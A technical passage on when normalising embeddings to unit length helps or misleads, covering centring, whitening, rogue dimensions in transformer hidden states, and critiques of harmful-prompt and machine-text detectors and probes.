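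Normalising hides how much of a direction is noise, although it doesn't cause these errors. The sine of the typical rotation φ is about σ√(d − 1)/R, where R is the norm measured after the noise, so a measured norm of 2.5 implies a typical rotation of 66° and a norm of 10 implies 13°. After normalising, a noisy representation with a cosine of 0.35 looks the same as a clean one that really lies 70° from its class.

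### Centring

To centre representations is to subtract their mean. If a whole domain undergoes the shift z′ = az + b, its mean m becomes m′ = am + b, and

z′ − m′ = a(z − m).

Centring each domain on its own mean cancels the offset b, and normalising then removes the scale a, so the two steps undo this kind of shift exactly. The order matters because normalising first divides b by a different norm for each input, and no single subtraction can then cancel it.

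Centring also moves the origin, which changes the angles. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 11° apart, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions.

But this requires knowing the mean of the new domain. Estimating it takes data, though not labels. If representations typically lie at a distance of 10 from their mean, the average of 100 of them misses the true mean by about 1, which is as large as the offset in the first example. With 10,000 representations, the error falls to about 0.1.

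Centring also assumes that the mix of classes stays the same. Suppose one entry of the representation is 0 for healthy eyes and 10 for diseased ones. If half of the hospital's patients have the disease but only a tenth of the people at the screening clinic do, the means are 5 and 1. Centring then moves healthy eyes to −5 at the hospital and −1 at the clinic, even though the change of camera had no effect on this entry. A boundary at 0 after centring corresponds to an original value of 5 at the hospital but only 1 at the clinic.

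### An offset between video collections

In *SphereVAD*, normalising leaves most of the shift in place. The method uses representations from inside Qwen3.5, a large pretrained model for text and images, to look for violence, crime and other unusual events in video. It builds prototypes of normal and abnormal scenes from about 2,000 synthetic images, then compares real videos with them.

The angles of 5° to 8° mentioned earlier remain after normalising. *SphereVAD* also gives the distances between the unnormalised averages, which help show whether the norm changed as well.

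| Real collection | Angle from synthetic average | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| XD-Violence | 5.4° | 14.29 |
| UBnormal | 6.5° | 17.34 |
| UCF-Crime | 8.2° | 21.74 |

Two vectors of equal length r at an angle θ are 2r sin(θ/2) apart. All three rows then give a length of about 152, so differences in direction can account for nearly all of the distance between the averages. (The angles come from averages of normalised vectors and the distances from averages of raw ones, so the match needn't be exact.)

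The representations also lie in a cone only about 13° wide, as they would with a large shared offset. *SphereVAD* centres them on the sphere. For a unit vector u and a mean direction m, it removes the part of u along m, leaving u − (u·m)m, and normalises the result. This keeps the direction from m to u but discards the angle between them. Centring raised AUROC from 75.42% to 81.20% on UCF-Crime and by 4.36 points on UBnormal. On XD-Violence, it raised average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct across all thresholds, by 1.84 points.

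The reason for the gain is less clear. *SphereVAD* proves that, in an idealised two-class model, centring never reduces the angle between the class means. In that model the overall mean lies between the two class means, so centring always puts them 180° apart. This would happen even if the classes overlapped almost completely, so the proof guarantees little about accuracy. On XD-Violence, centring widened the gap between normal and abnormal clips about tenfold, from 2.7° to 27.8°, but it also widened the spread about tenfold, from 1.7° to 17.1°.

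The explanation that centring aligns the synthetic and real domains is also doubtful, because the method subtracts a single mean, computed over both domains, from all the features. This leaves the offset between the domains unchanged. Removing that offset would require subtracting each domain's own mean.

The choice of mean still matters. The table compares no centring with centring on the synthetic mean, which is available in advance, and on the pooled mean, which requires the test videos. The last two columns also use a slightly different score. In *SphereVAD*'s separate test of that change, it adds about half a point.

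| Collection and measure | No centring | Synthetic mean | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| XD-Violence, average precision | 80.19 | 81.37 | 82.51 |
| UCF-Crime, AUROC | 75.42 | 78.31 | 81.68 |
| UBnormal, AUROC | 71.13 | 71.62 | 75.98 |

On UBnormal, almost all of the gain depends on data from the new domain. Most of the pooled data are real clips, so the pooled mean is close to the mean of the real clips. A system that must evaluate each clip as it arrives can't compute the pooled mean in advance. It has to use the synthetic mean instead, which works only if that mean is close enough.

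### Whitening

A shift can also stretch some directions more than others. Whitening corrects for this by centring the representations and then rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. With covariance matrix Σ, it replaces z with

w = Σ^(−1/2) (z − m).

Suppose the shift is z′ = Mz + b, where M is any invertible matrix. The covariance becomes MΣMᵀ. If we whiten each domain with its own mean and covariance, the whitened vectors of the two domains differ only by a rotation or reflection. The shift therefore does not change the angles between whitened vectors from the same domain.

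Whitening can't determine the remaining rotation between domains, so angles between them may be unreliable. A prototype from the old camera could still point the wrong way for the new one. If M only stretches the axes by positive amounts, and the feature entries are uncorrelated, no rotation remains and the old prototypes still work after whitening. Otherwise, the clinic needs labelled images, or photographs of the same eyes from both cameras, to find the rotation.

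Whitening also takes more data than centring, because a covariance matrix has many more entries than a mean. Directions with little variance are a particular problem because whitening enlarges them most, along with any noise they contain. Reusing the covariance from before the shift avoids estimating a new one, but assumes that the covariance hasn't changed.

### Backgrounds that predict the class

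The Waterbirds benchmark consists of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land, so a network can classify most of them correctly using the background.

Suppose a representation has one entry for the bird and one for the background. The classifier's prototypes are (1, 2), for typical water birds on water, and (−1, −2), for typical land birds on land. A water bird on land has the representation (1, −2). Its cosine is −0.6 with the water-bird prototype and 0.6 with the land-bird prototype, so the classifier labels it a land bird. Dividing by the norm doesn't correct the error, because the background has changed the direction.

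Training on the hypersphere doesn't prevent this either. CLIP learns to match images with captions by comparing normalised representations, yet *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP relies on the background when classifying Waterbirds images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a vision-language model's accuracy differed by 69.2 percentage points between images with and without a baby, and was 30.8% in the worse group.

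If v is a unit vector along the background direction, subtracting (z·v)v removes that direction from z. In the example, this turns (1, −2) into (1, 0), which is on the correct side. The class and background directions are perpendicular there, but they seldom are in real networks. If the class direction lies 45° from v, the subtraction also shortens it by 29%.

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) tested a projection of this kind and found only a limited improvement in accuracy on the worst-classified group, which in Waterbirds is a combination of bird and background. Adding a calibration step helped much more. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes a more selective approach, which splits the representation into contributions from different parts of the network, finds the ten most associated with location but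 not with the kind of bird, and replaces each with its average over the dataset. This raised both worst-group and average accuracy on Waterbirds for every model tested. Both approaches require someone to know which feature is misleading. Normalising doesn't require this, but it can't identify the misleading feature either.

### Deliberately altered images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input chosen to cause an error. If the last layer has no biases, a successful perturbation has to change the feature vector's direction. Adversarial training defends against these perturbations by including altered images in the training data.

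Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, combined adversarial training with a cosine classifier and a margin. They reason that with normalisation, the alterations to training images mainly change the direction of the features. Normalisation also stops the network from reducing its loss by lengthening the feature vectors of easy examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on altered images rose from 53.97% to 59.36% in a common test, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.75% to 86.19%.

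The gain disappears on AutoAttack, a stricter test that uses a standard combination of several attacks. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) reports for two kinds of adversarial training.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary classifier | Hypersphere embedding |
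|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 51.80 | 51.65 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.06 | 52.11 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 23.89 | 23.55 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.65 | 24.10 |

Hypersphere embedding is slightly worse in every row. The earlier gain may mean that normalising weakens one kind of perturbation without making the network much more robust in general. Fakorede and colleagues then added a penalty on the angle between an altered image and its correct class, and another that spreads the class weights apart. With both penalties, the result on CIFAR-10 was 52.69%, still below TRADES with an ordinary classifier. The result on CIFAR-100 was 25.32%, the best for that dataset.

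### When training leaves the angles undetermined

Even without distribution shift, the angle between two representations may be partly an accident of training. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of two learned vectors.

If a user has the vector (3, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the dot-product predictions are 4 and 2, and the film vectors are at right angles. Doubling the first entry of each film vector and halving the second, and doing the reverse for the user, gives (1.5, 2) for the user and (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) for the films. The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the film vectors are only 28° apart. Rescaling the original vectors the other way puts the films 152° apart.

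Whether training determines the scaling depends on how it penalises large values. Steck and colleagues analyse one penalty that acts only on the product of the learned matrices, so such rescalings don't change the loss. In one extreme case, with as many dimensions as items, one of these rescalings gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. A second penalty acts on the user vectors and item vectors separately, much as weight decay does. This makes the solution unique apart from rotations, which don't affect angles, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether its cosines are the best measure of similarity.

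They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with 50 dimensions per vector. The cosines between items varied greatly across permitted rescalings, even though the predictions were the same.

The last layer of a classifier has the same freedom. Doubling one entry of every representation and halving the matching entry of every class weight leaves all the scores unchanged. In a deep network, weight decay and the earlier layers restrict this freedom in ways that are hard to trace. Steck and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in deep networks, but their proofs and experiments cover only linear models. The gains from normalising in *Mahalanobis++* show that the directions in a trained classifier can still be useful. However, that method also whitens them in effect, which removes any dependence on the scale of each dimension.

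Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is normalising too late. Normalising after training can't undo an arbitrary rescaling, because the rescaling has already changed the directions. Bouhsine argues that requiring every item vector to have length 1 during training prevents any rescaling, because rescaling would break that requirement.

His proof has a gap. Normalising the two films gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying their first entries by 1.22 and their second entries by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have length 1 but are 60° apart instead of 90°. As before, adjusting the user's vector keeps the predictions the same. Enough items in varied directions would rule out this rescaling. However, a rotation followed by a rescaling also leaves the predictions unchanged, and ruling out all such combinations in 50 dimensions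 takes at least 1,275 items, more than the simulation had.

Bouhsine's advice is safest when the loss compares the same cosines that the system will use later, as in contrastive training on pairs of images. Training that compares only users with items, or only images with captions, constrains the angle between two items or between two images less directly.

### Checks to run before normalising

A clinic can test without disease labels whether the norm predicts the domain. It computes the AUROC for telling old photographs from new ones, using only the norm as the score. A value far from 0.5 in either direction means that the norms have shifted. A value of 0.5 doesn't rule out a shift, because two distributions with the same centre can differ in spread. A change in the mix of diseases could also shift the norms, so the clinic should repeat the test within each disease if it has labels.

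It should then check directly whether the norm predicts the disease, for example by training one simple classifier on the direction u and another on u and log r, and comparing them on held-out photographs from both cameras. If the norm improves accuracy on both, normalising would discard useful information. If it helps on the old camera and hurts on the new one, the norm is a misleading feature, and removing it makes sense.

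To see how far the classes move, the clinic can compute the average direction of each disease's photographs from each camera, then measure the angle between cameras for the same disease. The clinic can judge the size of this angle by comparing it with the angle to the nearest other disease, since a shift of 7° is minor if the classes are 60° apart but serious if they are 10° apart. It also needs to compare the shift with the angle between the averages of two random halves of the disease's photographs from a single camera, because averages differ by chance even without a shift. In 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per entry and class means of length 4, two averages of 20 photographs each would differ by about 10° by chance.

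How well the cosine measures similarity can depend on how much of the variance lies in a single dimension. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text models. When the most variable dimension held less than 1% of the total variance, the best alternative improved on the cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with the correct similarities. Above 1%, the average improvement was 0.055, and it persisted after normalising. The 1% threshold comes from these text models, so it may not suit an image network.

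The most informative test uses photographs of the same eyes from both cameras. The clinic can fit z′ = az + b to the pairs, once with b fixed at zero and once with b free, and compare the errors on pairs it left out of the fit. If a alone fits well, normalising should be enough. If b improves the fit a lot, the clinic should subtract b, or centre each camera's representations on their own mean, before it normalises. If both fits are poor, the new camera has changed the representations in a more complicated way, and the clinic probably needs to retrain the network on photographs from that camera.

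## Hidden states of language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a hidden state for each token at every layer. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier, on these states, for example to detect harmful requests. Like the clinic's classifier, a probe can use the whole state z or only its direction u. But the norm of a hidden state has different causes from the norm in an image classifier. Hidden states also raise a new problem, since a few entries of z can almost entirely determine u.

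### What sets the norm

Most language models are transformers. A transformer layer, or block, computes an update from the current hidden state and adds it to that state. The running sum is known as the residual stream. Each block usually makes two additions, one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. If a is an update, the new squared norm is

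‖z + a‖² = r² + ‖a‖² + 2 z·a.

An update at right angles to the state always lengthens it. A model with 32 blocks makes 64 additions. If each update has length 1, their sum has a norm of 8 when they are all perpendicular to one another and 64 when they all point the same way. Llorente-Saguer (2026) says in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* that the norm grows steadily with depth, and gives this as one reason to measure angles. The growth is typical but not guaranteed, because an update that points strongly enough against the state shortens it.

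The norm also depends on the token's position. In models that generate text from left to right, each token's state is computed from only that token and earlier ones, so the first token's state contains nothing about the rest of the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reports that a few entries of the hidden states can be up to 100,000 times larger than others, often at the first token or at punctuation. These entries stay nearly the same whatever the input, and the models perform badly without them.

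These entries can distort an average over tokens. If the first state has a norm of 2,000 and each of the next 100 has a norm of 20, the first contributes as much to the average as the other 100 combined, even if those all point the same way.

### RMS normalisation

Llama, Qwen and many other models apply root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation to the state before each attention or feed-forward step. The root mean square of a state with d entries is

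RMS(z) = √(Σ_i z_i² / d) = r/√d.

The operation divides every entry by this number and multiplies it by a learned gain g_i, which gives

g_i z_i / RMS(z) = √d g_i u_i.

The norm r has cancelled, as it does in layer normalisation. Each step therefore computes its update from the direction of the state, after a learned rescaling of each dimension. (GPT-2 uses layer normalisation instead. BERT and RoBERTa apply it after each addition, which stops the norm from building up from block to block.)

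The norm still matters when a block adds its update to the hidden state, because the same update turns a long state less than a short one, as the camera's offset did in the previous section. Doubling a state halfway through the network can therefore change the output. After the last block, the model normalises the state once more before computing the probabilities of the next token, so the final state's norm can't affect the prediction. That norm may still carry information about the text, which a probe on the final state can use.

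The gains also change angles. The state (3, 4) lies 53° from the first axis. With gains of 1 and 0.1, it becomes proportional to (3, 0.4), which lies 8° from that axis. The cosine between two raw states can therefore differ a lot from the cosine between the vectors that the next step receives.

### When a few dimensions dominate the cosine

A cosine is the sum of the products u_i v_i over all dimensions, so one can measure each dimension's contribution. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using four transformers with 768 dimensions. They then removed the dimensions that contributed most and recomputed the cosines. The last two columns of the table give the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

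| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top dimension | Explained without top 1 | Explained without top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% | 99% |

In BERT's layer 11, removing one dimension out of 768 almost completely changes which tokens count as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel call such dimensions rogue dimensions. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, has none. Rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

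A dimension can contribute heavily to cosine similarity without being important to the model. Setting the dominant dimensions of the last layer to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. This is consistent with the finding that models need their massive activations, which can matter in earlier layers even if the output layer hardly uses them.

A large entry that varies between tokens decides which pairs look similar. A large entry that stays constant has a less obvious effect, which is to make the cosine depend on length again. Suppose every vector has an extra entry c, much larger than the others. The cosine between (c, x) and (c, y) is then approximately

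1 − ‖x − y‖² / (2c²),

so ranking by cosine is almost the same as ranking by the Euclidean distance between x and y.

In the first section's example, the representation (4, 3) was closer in angle to the prototype (10, 0) of class A than to the prototype (0, 5) of class B, and doubling it made no difference. If all three vectors have a third entry of 100, (4, 3) lies 3.8° from A and 2.6° from B, so B is now nearer. Doubling the original two entries to (8, 6) puts it 3.6° from A and 4.6° from B, so A is nearer again. Normalising therefore no longer protects against changes in the length of the ordinary entries. The large third entry is realistic, because XLNet's last layer has a dimension with an average of 180, while the entries in the other dimensions average about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8.

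### Standardising each dimension

The simplest remedy is to replace each entry with

(z_i − m_i) / s_i,

where m_i and s_i are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension over a sample of text. Every dimension then has the same variance and contributes equally to the average squared length. This is whitening without the correlations between dimensions, so it needs only 2d estimated numbers. It has to come before dividing by the norm, for the same reason as centring.

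Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardisation on 4,577 pairs of English words that people had rated for similarity. It brought the cosines closer to the ratings in nearly all layers of all four models, with the early layers of BERT as the exception. The last layers, which had seemed poor at representing meaning, afterwards did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also had very high variance.

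The mean m_i and standard deviation s_i depend on which tokens they are computed from. Suppose that in one dimension the first of every 128 tokens has the value 1,000, and the rest vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation over all tokens is then 88, so standardising shrinks the variation among ordinary tokens by a factor of 88 and nearly deletes the dimension. If a probe uses only the last token, its means and standard deviations should be computed from last tokens.

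There is less evidence on later models. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compares cosines before and after standardising for models including Llama 2, on sentences containing noun compounds. For Llama 2, the rank correlation between the two sets of cosines was 0.96 for natural English sentences, 0.65 for neutral English ones, 0.96 for natural Portuguese ones and 0.93 for neutral Portuguese ones. Standardising therefore changed the order of the pairs a lot only for the neutral English sentences, and the correlations don't show which order was better. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but for a newer model, Parupudi's measure from the previous section, the share of the variance in the most variable dimension, can quickly show whether one dimension dominates.

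### An angle to a reference direction

Several detectors from 2026 use the directions of hidden states. LatentBiopsy, the method in Llorente-Saguer's paper, looks for harmful prompts without using any harmful examples to fit the detector. It takes the last token's state at one layer for 200 safe prompts and finds their first principal component c, the direction in which these states vary most. For a new prompt it measures the angle

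θ = arccos(u·c).

It then fits a Gaussian to the angles of the safe prompts and flags a new prompt if its angle is far from their mean in either direction.

Llorente-Saguer tested the method on two small model families, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with three versions of each, including one altered so that it no longer refuses requests. AUROC for telling harmful prompts from safe ones ranged from 0.937 to 0.964. The altered versions scored within 0.005 of the ordinary chat versions, so the signal doesn't depend on the direction the alteration removed.

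Harmful prompts lay on opposite sides of the safe ones in the two families. The table gives average angles to c in the base models, converted to degrees. The last column uses −c instead of c for the second model.

| Prompts | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B, c reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 67° | 104° | 76° |
| Harmful | 104° | 78° | 102° |

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since c and −c describe the same line of greatest variance. Reversing c in one family turns each angle θ into 180° − θ and makes the two families look much alike. The apparent reversal between families, which Llorente-Saguer treats as an open question about their architecture or training, may therefore have no meaning. Flagging angles on both sides of the mean is still sensible, because the score is the same for either sign.

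A dominant dimension could also affect c. If one entry of the hidden state varies far more than the others, the first principal component points almost along that entry's axis, and θ mostly measures how large the entry is relative to the rest of the state. Checking whether one entry of c is much larger than the others would show whether this happens in a given model.

It is unclear how much LatentBiopsy gains from ignoring the norm. Euclidean distance from the average safe state came close to LatentBiopsy in the chat and altered versions of Qwen2.5. The cosine with the average safe state did slightly better than LatentBiopsy in those two versions, by 0.009 and 0.004, but worse in the other four, by 0.008 to 0.050.

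The test prompts differed from the fitting prompts less than the headline result implies. The safe test prompts come from Alpaca-Cleaned, the same collection as the 200 fitting prompts, and the harmful ones all come from another collection, AdvBench. The harmful prompts' angles have a standard deviation of only 2° to 3°, compared with 10° to 16° for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer suggests that the AdvBench prompts share a narrow sentence template, in which case the detector may partly be detecting the template. However, it doesn't flag every unfamiliar source, since in all six models it perfectly separated the harmful prompts from those in a third collection, XSTest, which are harmless but aggressively worded. All three collections are in English. The results are also for the layer that performed best on the test data, though even the worst layer had an AUROC above 0.88.

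The false alarm rate is too high for screening ordinary traffic. On the best model, the detector caught 90% of harmful prompts with 93% precision on equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts, which implies that it flagged about 7% of the safe ones. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, about 88% of the flagged prompts would be safe.

### Normalising at every layer

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measure how a prompt's state changes from layer to layer. Their detector, HERALD, learns one direction v for each layer from labelled harmful and safe prompts. The formula is

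v ∝ S⁻¹ (m_harm − m_safe),

where m_harm and m_safe are the average states of the two classes and S is the covariance within the classes. At each layer the detector computes the cosine between v and the last token's state. It then summarises the resulting sequence of cosines with seven numbers, such as the final value and the first layer at which the cosine becomes large, and passes these to a very small neural network.

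Without normalisation, a rise from one layer to the next could just mean that the hidden state's norm grew. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested this by leaving out each normalisation in turn. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the harmful and safe classes.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vector normalised | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
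| Only v normalised | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| v and the hidden state normalised | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The paper's text gives the gain as 1.3 to 1.8 points, but its table shows 1.8 to 2.3 points for normalising both vectors. Normalising the hidden state accounts for 1.2 to 1.5 points of the gain in the table.

The factor S⁻¹ reduces the weight of dimensions that vary a lot within the classes, so a rogue dimension may have little influence on v. It can still affect the cosine, which divides by the norm of the raw state. If the rogue dimension makes up most of that norm, normalising mainly divides by the size of its entry. Standardising the states before normalising them would avoid this.

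In the same tests, using the first token's state instead of the last token's lowered F1 only to between 79.3 and 82.4. This is hard to explain, because the first token's state in these models can't depend on later tokens. If every prompt opens with the same start marker, that state is identical for all of them, and no classifier could use it to do better than chance. Even if "first token" means the first token of the user's text, an F1 near 80 is surprisingly high. This casts some doubt on all the tests, including the differences of one or two points from normalising.

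It is also unclear which data the normalisation test used. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe it as a test on WildGuardMix, which supplied the training prompts, but the full detector's scores match its averages over eight collections. If the figures are those averages, seven of the eight collections were absent from training. The training prompts are mostly in English, so this wouldn't test a change of language.

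They did test larger changes of source, but only with normalised states. The table shows how much F1 fell when the detector was trained on a different collection instead of WildGuardMix.

| Training data | Test data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | HarmBench | −12.7 | −12.7 | −8.8 |
| Aegis | XSTest | −9.9 | −10.8 | −8.5 |
| HarmBench | Aegis | −4.2 | −5.3 | −3.5 |
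| HarmBench | WildGuardMix | −6.2 | −5.9 | −2.0 |

The losses are often several times larger than the gain from normalising. Some of the loss may come from less varied training data, but the cosines with v don't transfer perfectly between collections. Two simpler detectors also lost accuracy, and HERALD remained more accurate than both in every test.

### When norms hardly vary

Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, use hidden states to tell text by language models from text by people. They feed the text to a separate "observer" model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, and average its hidden states over the last quarter of the tokens and the last eight layers. They then divide the average by its norm. With a mean direction μ₁ for machine text and μ₀ for human text, the score is

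(μ₁ − μ₀)·u,

which is a cosine classifier with two classes. The "steering" is a learned vector that they add to the observer's states at an intermediate layer to push the two classes apart.

The averaged states already had similar norms before normalisation, so normalising them discards little information. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean norm was about 18.8 on each of four kinds of text, with little variation. The norms for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-J-6B also varied little.

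Liang and Li attribute the similar norms to RMS normalisation, but that operation acts on the input to each step and leaves the residual stream itself as long as before. GPT-J also uses layer normalisation instead. Averaging is a more likely cause. Suppose each token's state is a shared vector of length 15 plus an independent deviation of length 20, so a single state has a norm of about 25. An average over n tokens has a norm of about

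√(15² + 20²/n),

which is 15.2 for 64 tokens. For 4 tokens it is 18.0, so in short texts the norm would partly reflect the number of tokens. The direction would be noisier as well, with a typical angle of 34° to the shared vector instead of 9°.

The norm also affects the direction of the average, because longer states contribute more to it. If one state has length 10 along one axis and another has length 40 along a perpendicular axis, their average lies 76° from the first axis. Normalising each state before averaging would make the angle 45°. Normalising only after averaging therefore gives more weight to layers with longer states.

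The tests cover real changes in the source of the text. A detector trained on ChatGPT text caught all the new ChatGPT text, 92% of the text from Google's PaLM and 83% of the text from Claude Instant, while flagging 1% of human texts. The training and test texts were the same kinds of writing, namely paper abstracts, news summaries, stories and reviews. In a separate test, a detector trained on this material, which averaged about 267 tokens per text, classified texts of fixed lengths from three other collections.

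| Tokens | AUROC | Machine text caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.911 | 61% |
| 512 | 0.967 | 79% |
| 1,024 | 0.994 | 96% |
| 4,096 | 0.9999 | 99% |

Longer texts made the task easier, as expected if averaging removes noise. The result at 256 tokens was low even though that is close to the average training length, whereas AUROC was 0.989 in another test on the original kinds of writing. The observer models differed slightly between the two tests, but the gap suggests that the change of source hurt performance more than the change of length.

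Normalising explains little of the good results. Without the steering vector, the normalised scores of human and machine text overlapped by 14% for Claude Instant and 18% for PaLM after training on ChatGPT text. Average AUROC also depended heavily on the observer. It was 99.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, 76.5% with Gemma-2-9B and 68.5% with Mistral-7B, although the method normalised the states in the same way each time.

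### Testing a probe on unseen data

A linear probe flags a state if w·z + b is positive. If w has length 1 and makes an angle θ with z, the condition is

r cos θ > −b.

A probe with b = −4 flags a state of norm 20 if the cosine is above 0.2, but a state of norm 10 only if the cosine is above 0.4. Suppose someone trains it on short statements to recognise deceptive answers, then applies it to long conversations. If the states in the conversations have smaller norms, the probe will miss deceptive answers even when their directions haven't changed. Normalising the states prevents this error, but it doesn't help if the direction associated with deception is different in conversations.

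AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when a probe's threshold no longer works well. If every norm in the new data is half as large, the order within that data does not change, but the threshold chosen on the training data flags far fewer states. A comparison of raw and normalised probes should therefore also report accuracy at that threshold.

The comparison needs at least three probes trained on the same examples: one using raw states, one using states divided by their norms, and one using states standardised and then divided by their norms. Without the third, the researcher couldn't tell whether a poor result for normalising was due to a single dominant dimension. The researcher should change the source, length and language of the test data separately, since a probe may work after one change and fail after another. For a truthfulness probe, each true statement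 should have a false counterpart of the same length and form, so that differences in token count don't make the norm predictive of truth. For harmful prompts, Mohammad and Bayazıt's tests across collections already provide most of the design and would need only a second run with unnormalised hidden states.
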